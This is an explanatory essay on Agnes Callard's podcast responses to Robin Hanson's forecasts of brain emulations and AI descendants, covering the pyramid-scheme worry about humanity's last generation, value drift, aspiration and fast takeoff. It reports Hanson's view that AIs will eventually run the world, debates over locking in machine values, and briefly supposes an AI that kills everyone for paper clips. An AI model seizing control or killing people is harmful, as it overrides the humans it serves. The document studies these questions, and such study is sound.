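# Agnes Callard's responses to Robin Hanson's brain-emulation and AI futures

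## Hanson's forecasts and his conversations with Callard

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who writes about the long-run future. Agnes Callard is a philosopher at the University of Chicago who works on ancient ethics and on how people acquire new values. They host a podcast together, and in several episodes Callard has questioned Hanson's forecast that machine minds will do nearly all the work and eventually run the world. She has asked what meaning such a future could give to present lives, how far anyone can foresee or control what those minds will value, and why a person would hope to come back as one of them. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) gives the fullest version of the forecast, and Hanson himself brings up the book when they talk.

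### The em scenario

An em, or brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular scanned human brain that behaves as that brain would. Hanson assumes that people will learn to make ems cheaply, perhaps within a century, and then works out the consequences with standard economics, physics and social science. In 2026, he told Geoff Nielsen in Info-Tech's *Robin Hanson* that he chose ems over other kinds of AI because people already know a lot about human brains, and that knowledge would carry over to ems. The space of possible machine minds, he said, is enormous and hard to say anything about.

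Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, lists three technologies that must come before ems: fast, cheap computers; fast, cheap brain scanners; and detailed, effective models of brain cells. Engineers reproduce the cells and their connections without needing a theory of how brains produce thought, and if the model is good enough, it thinks. Since nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it, Hanson expects only a limited set of useful tweaks, so ems keep human habits of mind. They fall in love, many are religious, and after a few subjective centuries they grow too inflexible to compete with younger ems.

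The most important feature of brain emulations, or "ems", in Hanson's forecast is that they can be copied. A copy starts with all the memories and skills of the original and diverges from then on. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the example of Google filling a thousand openings for Ruby programmers by finding one very smart, very hard-working programmer and copying her a thousand times. Employers have little reason to copy anyone but the best, so Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original human. He compares the typical em to today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

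Wages then fall, because as long as an em earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another copy, and each extra copy pushes the wage down. Wages stop falling near the cost of hardware rental, power and cooling. Hanson estimates that almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of that cost by the time 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have 1,000 useful tweaks to offer. He calls such wages Malthusian and notes that most humans before industry lived near subsistence, as have almost all animals. Ems would be poor, but in virtual reality they need never feel hunger or sickness. They would work a great deal, perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day.

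"Spurs", copies that start in the morning and retire or end when the workday does, do most of the work. Hanson thinks ems will see a spur that ends as a part of themselves they choose not to remember. The Reason reviewer found this hard to believe, because each spur would be a fully aware mind with its own identity, and predicted conflict. Slate Star Codex argues that selection will solve the problem, because at least some ems will take Hanson's relaxed view and volunteer for copying, and the economy will leave the others behind. That may be right as a forecast, but it doesn't settle whether the relaxed ems are correct about what happens to them.

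Ems can run at different speeds, and over a very wide range the cost rises in proportion to the speed. A "kilo-em", which runs at a thousand times human speed, experiences about two years and nine months in one calendar day. Ems can also retire by running slowly. In Slate Star Codex's example, a year at human speed costs $100 and an em has saved $10. At a thousandth of human speed, a calendar year costs ten cents, which is what $10 earns at 1% interest, so the em can keep running indefinitely. It experiences about a week every twenty years, and the risk is that the much faster minds around it start a war in the meantime.

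The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks or every month. He attributes this mainly to factories being able to make workers as quickly as they make machines, so that a shortage of labour would no longer limit growth. He lists the idea that fast minds would be the cause among the myths about growth. He estimates the doubling time in two ways, from how long factories today take to produce their own mass in machines and from the historical trend in growth rates. By the rough figures he gave Nielsen, humanity's capacity doubled every quarter of a million years 20,000 years ago, every thousand years a millennium ago, and every 20 years in the last century.

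An economy that doubles every month grows nearly 17 million times larger in two years. Hanson thinks the em era may last only a year or two by the calendar before another era replaces it, one as strange to the ems as theirs is to us. Ems in his scenario typically run at kilo-em speed, a thousand times human speed, so a typical working clan would experience one or two thousand years in that time. Ordinary humans lose most of their jobs near the start of the era, but those who own capital live well on it, at least for a while.

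Hanson wrote that he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without that condition. He defends detailed forecasting with past successes, including a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins about life a century later. Slate Star Codex judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct, which is a reason to doubt Hanson's finer details, such as his two pages on em swear words. His argument about wages is stronger because it requires only that copying be cheap and that no authority be strong enough to restrict it. Hanson grants that tight global coordination could prevent the outcome, but adds that it would require surveillance on a scale that is hard to manage.

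### Fast growth without a fast takeoff

Hanson forecasts an economy that doubles every month, but he has spent years arguing against a fast takeoff, in which one AI system improves so quickly that it outruns the rest of the world within days to months. He sees these positions as compatible because he expects the world economy to speed up as a whole, with no single project leaving the others behind. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by a writer who remained unpersuaded, quotes his forecast of a transition sometime in the next few centuries that lasts roughly a decade, followed by an economy that doubles every few months or faster.

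Hanson's opponent from the beginning was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used to share a blog with him and thinks a fast takeoff would probably kill everyone. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Richard Hanania asked Hanson in 2023 what the main disagreement was. Hanson began by saying that the world has historically grown through a great many innovations, nearly all of them small compared with the whole, and that any one organisation has been a small part of the world. A fast takeoff, he argued, requires a venture that hardly anyone had noticed to outgrow everyone else before they can react. In Yudkowsky's version, the system's goals must also change drastically along the way.

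Hanania pressed Hanson on AI self-improvement. Hanson replied that corporations already improve themselves. A large firm is far more capable than any individual and constantly works to get better, but it improves slowly and among rivals. People already use code to improve code, and everything else to improve everything else, and the growth we see is the result. Hanson argued that anyone who predicts a sudden leap has to explain where a much easier way of improving things will come from.

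The other half of the case concerns what Hanson calls lumpiness, or how much progress comes in a few big chunks. He explained it to the research group AI Impacts in 2019, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. If human-level AI arrives in a single lump, at an unknown moment about two centuries off on average, then it has a one in 200 chance of arriving each year, which is enough to justify preparing now. If progress comes in many small pieces, people can see roughly how far along they are, and a field that is halfway there after decades of work will not finish in five years. Hanson thinks the evidence favours small pieces. The few most cited papers in a field collect only a small fraction of its citations, and the best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800.

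Hanania put the best counterargument to Hanson when he asked why something much smarter than humans wouldn't pull away from us, given that humans improve their world vastly faster than chimpanzees do. Hanson answered that investors already put money wherever improvement is cheapest, and that betting on the smartest companies doesn't beat the market. This is a good reply about differences among people and firms, but it is weaker against a mind well outside that range, which is the case Hanania raised. Hanania reports that Hanson puts the probability of a fast takeoff that ends the world at less than 1%. That figure covers both the takeoff and the catastrophe, so his probability for the takeoff alone could be higher.

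### How the forecast has fared

Hanson also estimated in the book that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and compared early safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. Later, when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, he guessed in a piece for The Blaze that emulations were still a bit more likely than language models to reach human level first.

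As of December 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain. Language models, which engineers train rather than write by hand, have taken on a good deal of the skilled work Hanson expected ems to do. The world economy is still far from doubling every month.

Hanson told Nielsen that he now fears a longer wait for the em future than he had hoped, though he still sees a substantial chance that the first human-level AI will be an em. That claim now seems to need some reason why progress on newly designed AI would stall. Which comes first matters for his exchange with Callard, because an em, unlike a newly designed mind, starts out as a copy of a human being.

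### AI as descendants

Hanson calls all such minds "descendants". He used the word at least as early as *Future Generations*, one of the first episodes of his podcast with Callard, where he counted both ems and more directly constructed minds as our possible descendants. By 2026 the term had become central to how he talked about AI. He told Nielsen that AIs will eventually be more capable than everything else and will therefore run the world, much as farmers replaced foragers and industrialists replaced farmers. Info-Tech titled the interview "AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)".

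He accepts this because he asks rather little of the future. Culture and values have already changed so much, he said, that it matters little to him whether later minds share his. Many people who worry about AI call such change value drift and want to stop it. Hanson wants there to be a great many more lives, about as content and meaningful as most human lives have been, and a civilisation that keeps growing in capacity and wisdom. Daniel Faggella's *Robin Hanson*, part of an interview series on what would make a worthy successor to humanity, is subtitled "A Successor Must be Adaptive".

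Hanson's advice to people alive during the change is mostly financial. They should try to join whichever groups are winning, and hold a broad portfolio so that they own a share of whatever grows. He also wants the transition to preserve property rights, and compares the humans of that time to today's retirees, whom the rest of society could rob but doesn't. He worries most about a world government or shared world culture competent enough to enforce rules against further expansion. He would be less troubled by AI that took over and filled the galaxy, though he agreed that killing off the humans would be "pretty bad".

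### Callard and the podcast

Callard had been thinking about the distant future in a different way. In her Aims of Education address at the University of Chicago, she asked students to think of their future as extending past their own deaths and the deaths of everyone they know, and offered an account of why people care about it. Much of her other work is about what she calls aspiration, the long, rational process of coming to hold a new value.

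Hanson launched the podcast *Minds Almost Meeting* with a blog post of the same name, in which he described himself as a futurist from science and engineering and Callard as a classicist from the humanities. He explains people by what shaped them in the past, while she explains them by what they aspire to. He wrote most about their difference in method. Talking to Callard had made him notice how much he relies on large formal systems such as physics, game theory and economics. He matches new questions to one of these whenever he can, because many people have used them for a long time and have weeded out many of the contradictions. He wrote that philosophers like Callard use few such structures "beyond simple logic". More people can follow their arguments as a result, but the philosophers must expect a good deal of incoherence, which he thinks is partly why they disagree so often and at such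 length. He still thought it worthwhile for some intellectuals to work her way.

This is Hanson's description, not Callard's, and *Future Generations* supports only part of it. When Callard raises a worry about humanity's last generation, he does turn almost immediately to the theory of repeated games. But later in the episode she tells him that two things he has said are in tension, and she does so without the kind of formal system he credits with finding contradictions.

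*Future Generations* is the main source for Callard's responses to the em scenario. In *Cryonics*, a later episode, she and Hanson discuss his plan to have himself preserved at very low temperature in the hope of coming back as an em. They also released episodes of *Minds Almost Meeting* on related subjects: *Utopia* (29 December 2022), *Transformative Choices* (26 April 2023), *Alignment and Competition* (17 May 2023), *Partiality* (24 May 2023) and *AI Risk*, with David Duvenaud as guest (31 May 2023). Their more recent recording, *Can We Change Values?*, is dated 11 December 2025.

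All of this comes from conversation, and none of it is a published critique of Hanson's book. Bram and Applied Divinity Studies interviewed the pair when their podcast was new, in *Agnes Callard and Robin Hanson on the secrets of communication*. Hanson described the podcast as a real conversation without a prepared script, and Callard said they had been pretty much strangers when they began. She also said she doesn't generally know what she is asking when she first asks a question: "I'm fishing around." Quite a few of her objections to Hanson start as questions like this, and she sometimes changes them after he answers.

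## Whether a future of machine minds can give present lives meaning

Callard opens *Future Generations* by asking Hanson to imagine that people learn nobody will ever have another child. She says the thought fills her with "panic and dread", more than the thought of her own death or even of the deaths of everyone she knows. Ems come up only later in the episode, and her sharpest objection to Hanson's view of them builds on this thought experiment.

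### The infertility scenario and the pyramid-scheme worry

Callard takes the infertility scenario from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's book *Death and the Afterlife*, which draws on P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. In this scenario, everyone now alive lives out a normal lifespan, but no more children are born. Scheffler still expects widespread apathy and despair, because so much of what people do, from cancer research to reading novels, belongs to a history that they assume others will continue. He concludes that in one specific sense the survival of the human race matters more to us than our own.

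Callard shares the reaction but thinks the conclusion leads somewhere terrible. In March 2020 Callard published an essay in The Point, *The End Is Coming*, in which she wrote of Scheffler's view that "he had better be wrong". She told Hanson that it makes humanity look like a pyramid scheme. In numbered steps, which are the writer's reconstruction, the worry goes like this:

1. If people learned that no more children would be born, most of what they do would stop seeming worthwhile, although nobody would die any sooner.
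2. So people's lives have meaning only if others come after them.
3. Those later lives must have meaning too, because working for the sake of meaningless lives can't give meaning to ours.
4. Humanity won't last forever, so some generation will be the last.
5. The last generation's lives therefore have no meaning, nor do the lives of the generation before it, and so on back to us.

Scheffler argues for something like the first two steps, though he speaks of many activities rather than all. The third step extends the problem to earlier generations. Without it, later people would only have to exist, so the last generation would be in trouble but the one before it would be fine because it would have successors. The philosopher Mark Johnston, who reviewed the book for Boston Review in 2014, argued that it's hard to require only that later people exist. He thought a future containing only "Mafia-like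 families" fighting across the galaxy, or people who did nothing except appear on reality shows, would sustain us no better than no future at all.

Johnston calls a requirement like this a "Ponzi condition", one that people can meet only if humanity goes on forever. His example is a dinner guest's claim that nobody can flourish without children who flourish. By that standard, the last people won't flourish because they will have no children, so their parents won't have flourished either, and so on back through every generation.

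### Hanson's replies

Hanson first doubted that people would fall apart. People cooperate much more in real disasters than in films, and he expected a last generation to be sad but rather high-minded. He compared it to living in a Mars colony and watching an asteroid kill the other 99% of humanity. Callard answered that a flood or an army gives people something to fight together, whereas this disaster is only a piece of knowledge, and that "the nothingness" horrifies her. Neither had any data on how people would react. Hanson does expect a milder version of the scenario. In another episode of Minds Almost Meeting, he told Callard that centuries of worldwide economic decline caused by low fertility were more likely than the em future.

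But the worry remains even without riots, as long as the last people would be right to find their lives pointless. Hanson's next reply addresses this more directly.

Hanson turned to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. If the players know which round is last, they cheat in it, because nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If each round has only a small chance of being the last, cooperation can survive. Hanson suggested taking the same attitude to humanity, since some generation will be the last but won't know that it is.

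This didn't reassure Callard. She thinks being far from the end only makes it easier to deceive ourselves while we go on "writing these empty checks".

An example constructed for this report shows why she is right. Suppose the value of each generation's lives is half the value of the next generation's. No generation follows the last one, so its value is zero. The generation before it gets half of zero, and so does every earlier one. If the end date is random, every possible date still gives each generation a value of zero, so the average is also zero.

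The next model gives each generation 10 units of value of its own plus half the next one's, so V(t) = 10 + ½V(t+1). The last generation has 10, the one before it 15, the one before that 17.5, and generations far from the end come close to 20. If any given generation has a 1% chance of being the last, the average is about 19.8. People who learned that they were last would lose about half of what they thought they had, which fits Hanson's prediction of sadness. If instead each generation had 1 unit of its own and nine-tenths of the next one's, they would lose nearly 90%, which is much closer to Callard's dread but still leaves them with some value.

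Hanson's game is like the version with 10 units. Suppose two players earn 3 each when both cooperate and 1 each when both cheat, while a player who cheats alone earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least one half. The players earn their 3 in every round, and the chance of future rounds only gives them a reason not to cheat. A random end preserves that reason. If they earned nothing in any round, it wouldn't matter how they played or whether they knew when the game would stop.

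Scheffler makes a related point in a passage that Johnston quotes. Suppose a powerful being could either restore humanity's future or give us a drug that made us falsely believe in one. We wouldn't think the two equally good, even if both motivated us. Ignorance of the end date is a bit like the drug, because it can keep people motivated without making them right.

Hanson also used a thought experiment to explore how much people value the future. One civilisation has a billion people and lasts 10 generations, and another has a million people and lasts 10,000, so each contains 10 billion lives. He said that people clearly prefer the long-lived one, although its members have far fewer contemporaries to meet, and took this to show that people value connection across time. Callard offered the more worrying explanation that people imagine themselves living in these worlds, and in the long-lived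 one they are probably far from the end.

The comparison goes back to *Is Time Us, Space Them?*, a blog post Hanson wrote with Katja Grace, which compares a civilisation of a hundred thousand people lasting a billion generations with one of a trillion people lasting a hundred. They explained the preference for the longer-lived civilisation by evolution. People compete with siblings and contemporaries far more than with ancestors or descendants, so a civilisation stretched across time seems full of allies. Hanson's *Space vs. Time Genocide* gives another explanation, that people think about the far future abstractly and so idealise it. He reported in February 2025 that a poll had confirmed the preference, but the poll doesn't show which explanation is correct. It would help to ask people to imagine being born into the last generation of the long-lived civilisation. If Callard is right, that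 civilisation should then lose much of its appeal. Hanson himself can't rely much on the preference, since he and Grace were inclined to reject the instinct as morally insignificant.

He then tried to show that the pyramid logic also applies among people alive at the same time. If my life has meaning only when I help others, and theirs only when they help others, who finally gets helped? He thought it might add up if everyone put 90% of the weight on others and 10% on themselves. Callard agreed: "I think altruism is a pyramid scheme." She pointed out that Aristotle considers lives devoted to pleasure, honour, money and virtue, but never one devoted to helping others. In ancient ethics, a person's good has to "come home" to that person. Hanson's 10% corresponds to the units of own value in the example above.

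Hanson's more promising reply was that people find meaning in being part of something larger than themselves. Someone who takes the family on holiday gets a holiday too. In the same way, a person can be proud of belonging to humanity and want its story to continue. Callard agreed that this isn't a pyramid scheme, as long as we and later people share in pursuing the good. She said that thinking "this is awesome, there should be more of it" is very different from thinking that something has value only if something else comes later.

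Callard had seen the second attitude in her own family. Her grandparents were Holocaust survivors, and every family decision had to be good for the children. She asked whether anyone ever gets the benefit if she lives for her children and they live for theirs. This question doesn't undermine Hanson's reply, because the holiday is already good for the person who pays for it. It is less clear how anyone can share a pursuit with people thousands of years away, since they can continue our work but can't do it with us.

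Callard also asked what Hanson would say if data proved her right and people did collapse into despair. He said they might have wanted to build something grand that would take many generations but could eventually be finished, and would now know that it never would be. She granted that such a project would at least be coherent, because it could succeed.

Antti Kauppinen (2014), in *Flourishing and Finitude*, calls a similar idea a meaning horizon. If a cure for cancer will help a hundred generations, a hundred-and-first may not make the search for it any more worthwhile. But he notes that a finite horizon doesn't stop the regress by itself, because if every generation needs flourishing successors, the last still lacks them. Hanson's threshold avoids this only if it applies to the total length of human history, so that reaching it secures meaning for everyone, including the last generation.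 Hanson doesn't always sound as though any total would be enough. In *Aliens*, another episode of the podcast, he told Callard that achievement needs no upper limit, and she replied that in that case there isn't really any such thing as success.

Kauppinen avoids this conclusion by rejecting the third step. On his view, our work needs a realistic prospect of making a positive difference to later people, but those people don't have to flourish. The second-to-last generation can help the last, so its efforts still have some point. Johnston denies that we depend so much on the future. For him, eating, conversation, raising children, dancing and telling stories bring a joy that doesn't need descendants to justify it. Kauppinen finds this a little shallow, likening it to Tolstoy's "licking the honey", but he thinks it is probably the best the last generation could do.

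Callard's own answer changed. In The Point she wrote that the last generation would have to be braver than we are, that humanists should help prepare it, and that she didn't know what its members could care about. In her 2022 Aims of Education address, she proposed an answer. She compared her horror at the infertility scenario to the horror of dying before she finishes a book. Humanity, she said, is on a quest to find out how to live, and we owe later people the idea of the quest, any progress we have made, and the hope of completing it. This is closer to Hanson's threshold than either of them notes, since a quest also has an end that people could reach. She leaves open whether the quest is worth joining if it is never completed.

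### The workaholic descendants

People fear that competition will take most of the joys on Johnston's list away from our descendants. Hanson himself described the fear that strong competition among machine minds could remove music, fiction and romance, on which humans spend a great deal of time but which don't obviously help them compete, and leave only "workaholic machines".

Callard took Hanson to be saying that we should accept such descendants, and she said this was in tension with his answer to the pyramid-scheme worry. He had said that a last generation would be sad but would still appreciate its life. Callard replied that people appreciate their lives through things like stories and love. She argued that trying to see lives without these things as valuable takes us back towards the pyramid scheme, because the more we try, the more we detach from our own way of valuing and invest in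 the future's, like a parent who gives up joy for a child's sake.

Hanson replied that there were other options, such as a world government that restrained competition. "Well, but you don't like that," Callard said, and he admitted he was "less enamored" of it. He then argued that the things people treasure arose through competition. She objected that arising through competition and being competitive "are not the same claim", and that plenty of bad things arose that way too.

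Hanson conceded much of this. He said the claim about origins was easier to defend, and that some human traits would no longer be optimal once the competition changed. But he expected related traits to replace them. Future stories may be nothing like those people told 100,000 years ago, but if storytelling is useful, somebody will still tell stories. He also thought traits deeply embedded in human nature would be hard to remove through competition, at least from ems in the short run.

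Callard's logic is right, because a trait that helped small bands of foragers could be purely a disadvantage in an economy of copied workers. Hanson therefore has to make the case for each trait separately. His point about embedded traits is better, but it applies to ems only while nobody can redesign a brain, and he allowed that newly designed minds could change much more.

The charge of tension is weaker, and Callard's own distinction between wanting more of a good thing and having value only through what follows explains why. I can value my life for its stories and love, and also think an em's life is good for some other reason, such as absorption in work it does well, without my life's value depending on the em's. In the numerical example, we keep our 10 units whatever our descendants are like. The pyramid scheme objection would apply only if Hanson held that our lives are worth living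 because theirs will be, and he never says so.

Still, Callard has found a gap, because if descendants may lack stories and love, Hanson needs some other way to tell whether their lives are good. He wants future lives to be about as content and meaningful as most human ones have been, but this restates the standard without showing how to apply it. His comfort in belonging to something larger also depends on whether those lives are good. Johnston writes that he would find a human future without valuable lives at least as demoralising as no future.

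Hanson's best defence comes in *Utopia*, where he questions how much our reactions to strange worlds can tell us. The episode starts with William James's stay at a planned community near Chautauqua, which had lectures, soda fountains and no crime. James enjoyed his week but was hugely relieved to leave. Hanson and Callard wondered whether people need struggle and sacrifice to enjoy what they have. If so, Hanson said, a huge population that barely survives might be nearly as happy per person as a small rich one. That population clearly resembles ems living on em wages, though neither of them mentioned this. Callard said such a world repelled her, just as the planned community did.

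Hanson replied that any world very different from ours may seem repugnant from a distance. A chapter of *The Age of Em* opens with a quotation from Herodotus about how every society thinks its own customs best. Callard gave the example of mourning a spouse, which by her figure lasts about three months. A world where nobody mourns sounds awful, and so does one where people mourn for 30 years, so the amount we are used to seems exactly right to us.

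This makes horror at em life poor evidence that em life is bad, though it isn't evidence that em life is good. It also weakens the first step of the pyramid-scheme worry, which relies on how people feel when they imagine a world they have never lived in. Callard also saw it as an argument against futurism, because if people are bad at thinking about the distant future, they should preserve the good things they already have.

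### If aliens carried on

Late in *Future Generations*, Callard asked Hanson how much it would comfort him if humanity died out but an alien civilisation lived on. He said it would. He expects there to be about one expanding civilisation for every million galaxies, and he expects us to meet them in roughly a billion years. He compared himself to an islander who watches lava come down the hill and remembers that people from another island once visited. He would still side with humanity over the aliens, but he wasn't sure how strongly.

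Aliens can't answer the pyramid-scheme worry because alien life will end too, as Callard told the students in Chicago. Whether they would comfort us is a separate question. Kauppinen imagines a "Reset Event", a catastrophe that destroys every trace of human activity but spares a few babies, whom friendly animals raise. Their descendants may flourish, but they know nothing about us, and he thinks this prospect would be about as demoralising as extinction. If he is right, aliens who had never heard of us would console us very little, and an em that remembered being human would be a much better heir.

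Callard draws a similar line in her address. She would accept aliens as our descendants if they read our books and inherited our questions, and she doesn't mind if future people have "robot bodies with 11 arms". She mentions *The Age of Em* in the address but doesn't apply this test to ems. An em that worked twelve hours a day could presumably pass if it spent some of its remaining time thinking about how to live.

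In *Aliens* Callard used Hanson's own comfort as an objection. If these alien civilisations will fill the universe anyway, why should it matter that our descendants, who may be AIs or ems and nothing like us, get a share of it? Hanson first answered that people would want the status of being among the winners. He then said that our region of space will otherwise stay empty until the aliens arrive, and that our descendants could live a great many worthwhile lives there in the meantime. Callard pointed out that there would be an enormous number of such lives anyway, and he agreed.

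A large total doesn't make an addition worthless, so Hanson's argument still gives a reason to fill the empty space, but no reason to care whether it is filled by our descendants or by aliens who get here early. To care about that, he needs the allegiance to humanity that he was unsure about. Scheffler has since put more weight on attachments of this kind. According to the New Statesman (2020), he thinks what people alive today care about may give us some of our strongest reasons to protect the distant future.

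## Whether the values of machine descendants can be foreseen or controlled

In *Future Generations*, Hanson pointed out that parents can't go into a child's mind and make sure the child likes their kind of music. He said that the builders of machine minds might be able to do this by adding controls that limit how the minds change. "Which then raises the issue, should you?" he asked. He and Callard never settled the question, but Callard argued that nobody could foresee the downsides of such controls.

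### Locking values in

Some of the people Hanson knows would use the controls, because they think value drift is, in his words, "a horrible evil". Katja Grace put the basic case to him in a recorded conversation. Lantz paraphrases her in *Tales from the Drift Wars* as saying that it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she considers good. Hanson answered that values have changed a great deal over the history of civilisation and that we should expect them to keep changing. Grace could accept this forecast and still want to stop the change.

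Decision theory gives another reason to dislike value drift. In a talk included in Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, Hanson explained that the standard theory divides a decision into values and beliefs about facts. People should update their beliefs as they learn, but the theory assumes that their values stay the same. Someone who fits this model and expects their values to change will usually want to prevent it, because their later self would pursue different goals.

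Hanson is more relaxed. He described a family that has run a grocery for ten generations and disowns the children for going into software. Most people would find that petty, though nearly every parent would stop embracing a child who became different enough. Many readers of *The Age of Em* told him that ems are already past that point and that they would rather everything ended. He replied that our ancestors would have been horrified by us too. He has also long looked to law as a way to live with minds that want different things. His 2009 blog post on the subject, which Hanania lists among Hanson's main pieces on AI, is titled "Prefer Law to Values".

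Callard wasn't sure that the horror matters much. She said that the ancients also wanted to lock in their values and that every generation complains about the young. She argued that future people don't need our permission to change and may change more if we object, as children can rebel more against restrictive parents.

Comparing machine descendants to children works fairly well for ems but badly for minds that somebody can edit at will. A strict parent can control what a teenager does without changing what the teenager wants, but an engineer who could change a mind's desires would remove its reason to rebel. Hanson expects em engineers to have only a limited set of useful tweaks, so ems would start out about as hard to control as children. Today's language models are somewhere in between, since engineers can retrain them but can't insert a value and be sure it will hold. Even a perfect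 way to make values permanent would work only if every builder used it and later minds kept it.

Such locks also face a moral objection. Dale and Saad note in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that some AI systems may be moral patients, meaning that their interests count morally, and that we may then owe them some autonomy over their own values. This objection seems stronger against preventing a mind from ever revising its values than against choosing its initial ones, since every mind gets its first values from somewhere. It applies most clearly to ems, because they are copies of people.

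### Gains nobody could foresee

Callard's main argument doesn't depend on rebellion. Set out in steps, which are a reconstruction of what she said in conversation, it goes like this:

1. People in the past treasured a certain family structure, small communities, and war as something every man should have fought in.
2. Giving these things up brought very large rewards.
3. Nobody could have foreseen the rewards, or the mental agility and creativity that people would use to reap them. Callard calls Aristotle the most capacious mind she has ever encountered, but she doesn't think he could have described 2020 well.
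4. Our descendants, including AIs and emulations, will also have possibilities that we haven't considered.
5. How far we should accept value drift depends on how much potential there is for new kinds of greatness.
6. If the potential is big enough, we won't be able to predict it, and so we won't be able to control it.

The last step of Callard's argument is the weakest, because people can prevent a change without knowing what it would have led to. If builders could freeze the values of machine minds, they could do so without knowing what they were giving up. That ignorance is a good reason to hesitate, but unforeseen changes can also be disasters, and Callard considers only the rewards.

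Hanson questioned the second step. He said that we see big gains from our point of view, but we don't know that the ancients would have called them gains. Callard agreed at once and said her point was only that nobody had foreseen the changes.

This concession weakens her position more than she acknowledged. Suppose people today rate a locked future at 10 and a drifting one at 4, while the descendants who result from the drift rate their own world at 100 and the locked one at 10. The drift is a gain of 90 on the descendants' scale but a loss of 6 on ours. Almost any change will look good to the minds it has shaped. Beren Millidge, in his keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, described the familiar nightmare of an AI that kills everyone and turns them into paper clips, and that AI would also be delighted with the result.

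Hanson's favourite example, the change from foraging to farming, has the same problem. By most accounts, he said, it made individual lives worse. Farmers worked longer hours, ate a narrower diet and caught more diseases, and they had slavery, war and class inequality. Foragers who could see only that far ahead would have been quite reasonable to refuse it. Callard suggested that the benefits of such changes may be invisible beforehand, so there is no point in trying to show them to people. Hanson thought it was enough to give people many historical cases and say that the benefits are "probably there".

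But the people who judge those cases are descendants of the farmers, and all the cases involve human beings. Hanson admitted that many people happily accept every human culture in history but not machine minds. Callard compared them to someone who has watched others step safely out of a transporter and still wonders about their own trip.

### Aspiration

Callard needs something besides the changed minds' approval that would make a change of values an improvement. Her work on aspiration offers one possibility, although she didn't use it in this argument. She explained it to Hanson in the Minds Almost Meeting episode *Aspiration*, which he posted in the same first batch as *Future Generations*. He told her that he mostly heard about changing values in discussions of AI risk, where people fear it and wonder how to prevent it. He was surprised that people might want to change their own.

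Callard defines aspiration as the rational process, extended over time, of coming to value something new for its own sake. She distinguishes it from ambition, self-cultivation and openness, which resemble it. An ambitious person pursues a difficult goal, such as a big career, whose value they already appreciate. Someone who learns to enjoy exercise for the sake of their health is engaged in what she calls self-cultivation, because they valued health all along. Openness takes less effort than aspiration, since an open person only waits to see whether they like something. A person who aspires to love classical music tries to like it by paying attention to whatever is good in it, which takes time and can fail.

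Hanson tested the definition by asking whether his values would have changed if he went to Paris and found that he liked the quiet streets and well-spaced lights. Callard said they would not have changed if he already liked such things, but they would have if he had always hated cities and walking at night, and came home able to explain a kind of beauty he had never known a city could have.

Hanson preferred to say that he had learned what his values were. In decision theory, each possible state of the world has a fixed value, and learning rules some states out. Suppose that before a trip to Paris, Hanson thinks he is equally likely to be someone who would rate it 8 or someone who would rate it 2, so his estimate is 5. After a lovely week there, he rules out the second possibility and his estimate rises to 8, but neither original rating has changed.

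Callard replied that people can learn what is valuable in much the same way that they learn geometry. When a student learns that a square built on the diagonal of another square has twice its area, they learn something new. It would be odd to say they merely discovered that they had always been the sort of person who thought so. She could even accept Plato's idea that we recollect what we already know, provided the stock of hidden values was large enough. Hanson said he wasn't convinced that the difference mattered.

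For a person visiting Paris, the difference between changing values and learning about fixed ones may not matter. After any change of taste, someone can describe a set of possible states that makes the change look like learning. But a builder who wants to fix a machine's values has to describe the possibilities in advance, and Callard's point about Aristotle was that nobody can. She also says that people who aspire to something are inarticulate about it because they have only a glimmer of what they are after. If the person coming to hold a value can't yet describe it, a builder could hardly specify it.

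Callard's own aspiration is for people to live in a way that they can put into words and discuss, without shying away from any part of it. Hanson proposed starting with something easier, by having intellectuals study the average person's motives and tell everyone else what they found. Callard thought this was no substitute, and compared it to finding modern art too hard to appreciate and counting the people who go in and out of the museum instead. She said that someone who wants to value music only to impress people may find an easier way to impress them, but that there is no other way to value music.

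Callard's account would justify changes in which machine minds come to see more of what is valuable, but not every change that competition forces on them. Aspiration is something a person does by learning, and the change to farming mostly didn't happen that way. In Hanson's telling, many foragers looked at farming and refused, but farming spread anyway because of larger evolutionary pressures. Telling the two kinds of change apart from outside would be hard, particularly early on, when the minds themselves couldn't explain what they were learning to care about. Many ems would also have little time for aspiration, which takes years, because they would be spurs that end with the workday.

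### Adding values

When Callard and Hanson discussed the subject again in the December 2025 Minds Almost Meeting episode *Can We Change Values?*, Hanson was the one recommending change. He said that people have picked up many beliefs and values quickly and carelessly, so they should be ready to reconsider nearly all of them. He also said that values clearly change, although standard decision theory assumes they don't. In *Aspiration* he had tried to explain most such changes as learning about values that stayed the same.

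Callard then wanted to limit what counts as changing one's own values. In her account, valuing something involves believing that it is valuable, wanting to engage with it, and being liable to feelings such as loss or jealousy over it. She believes square dancing is valuable but has no interest in it, so she doesn't value it herself. Doubting means asking whether something is true, so only the belief can be doubted. She concluded that we change our values by coming to appreciate some things more fully, after which others fade. As a student, for example, she collected books until she realized that what she loved was the ideas in them.

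Hanson thought this was much too narrow. He said people can choose their friends or films knowing the effect on their values, look harder at the consequences of what they want, or check whether their choices in similar cases are consistent. Callard replied that a person's values can change in many ways without the person being the one who changes them. If a pill could give someone a belief, she said, taking it wouldn't be like examining the belief and finding it true. Hanson said he didn't care whether a method met her standard as long as it worked.

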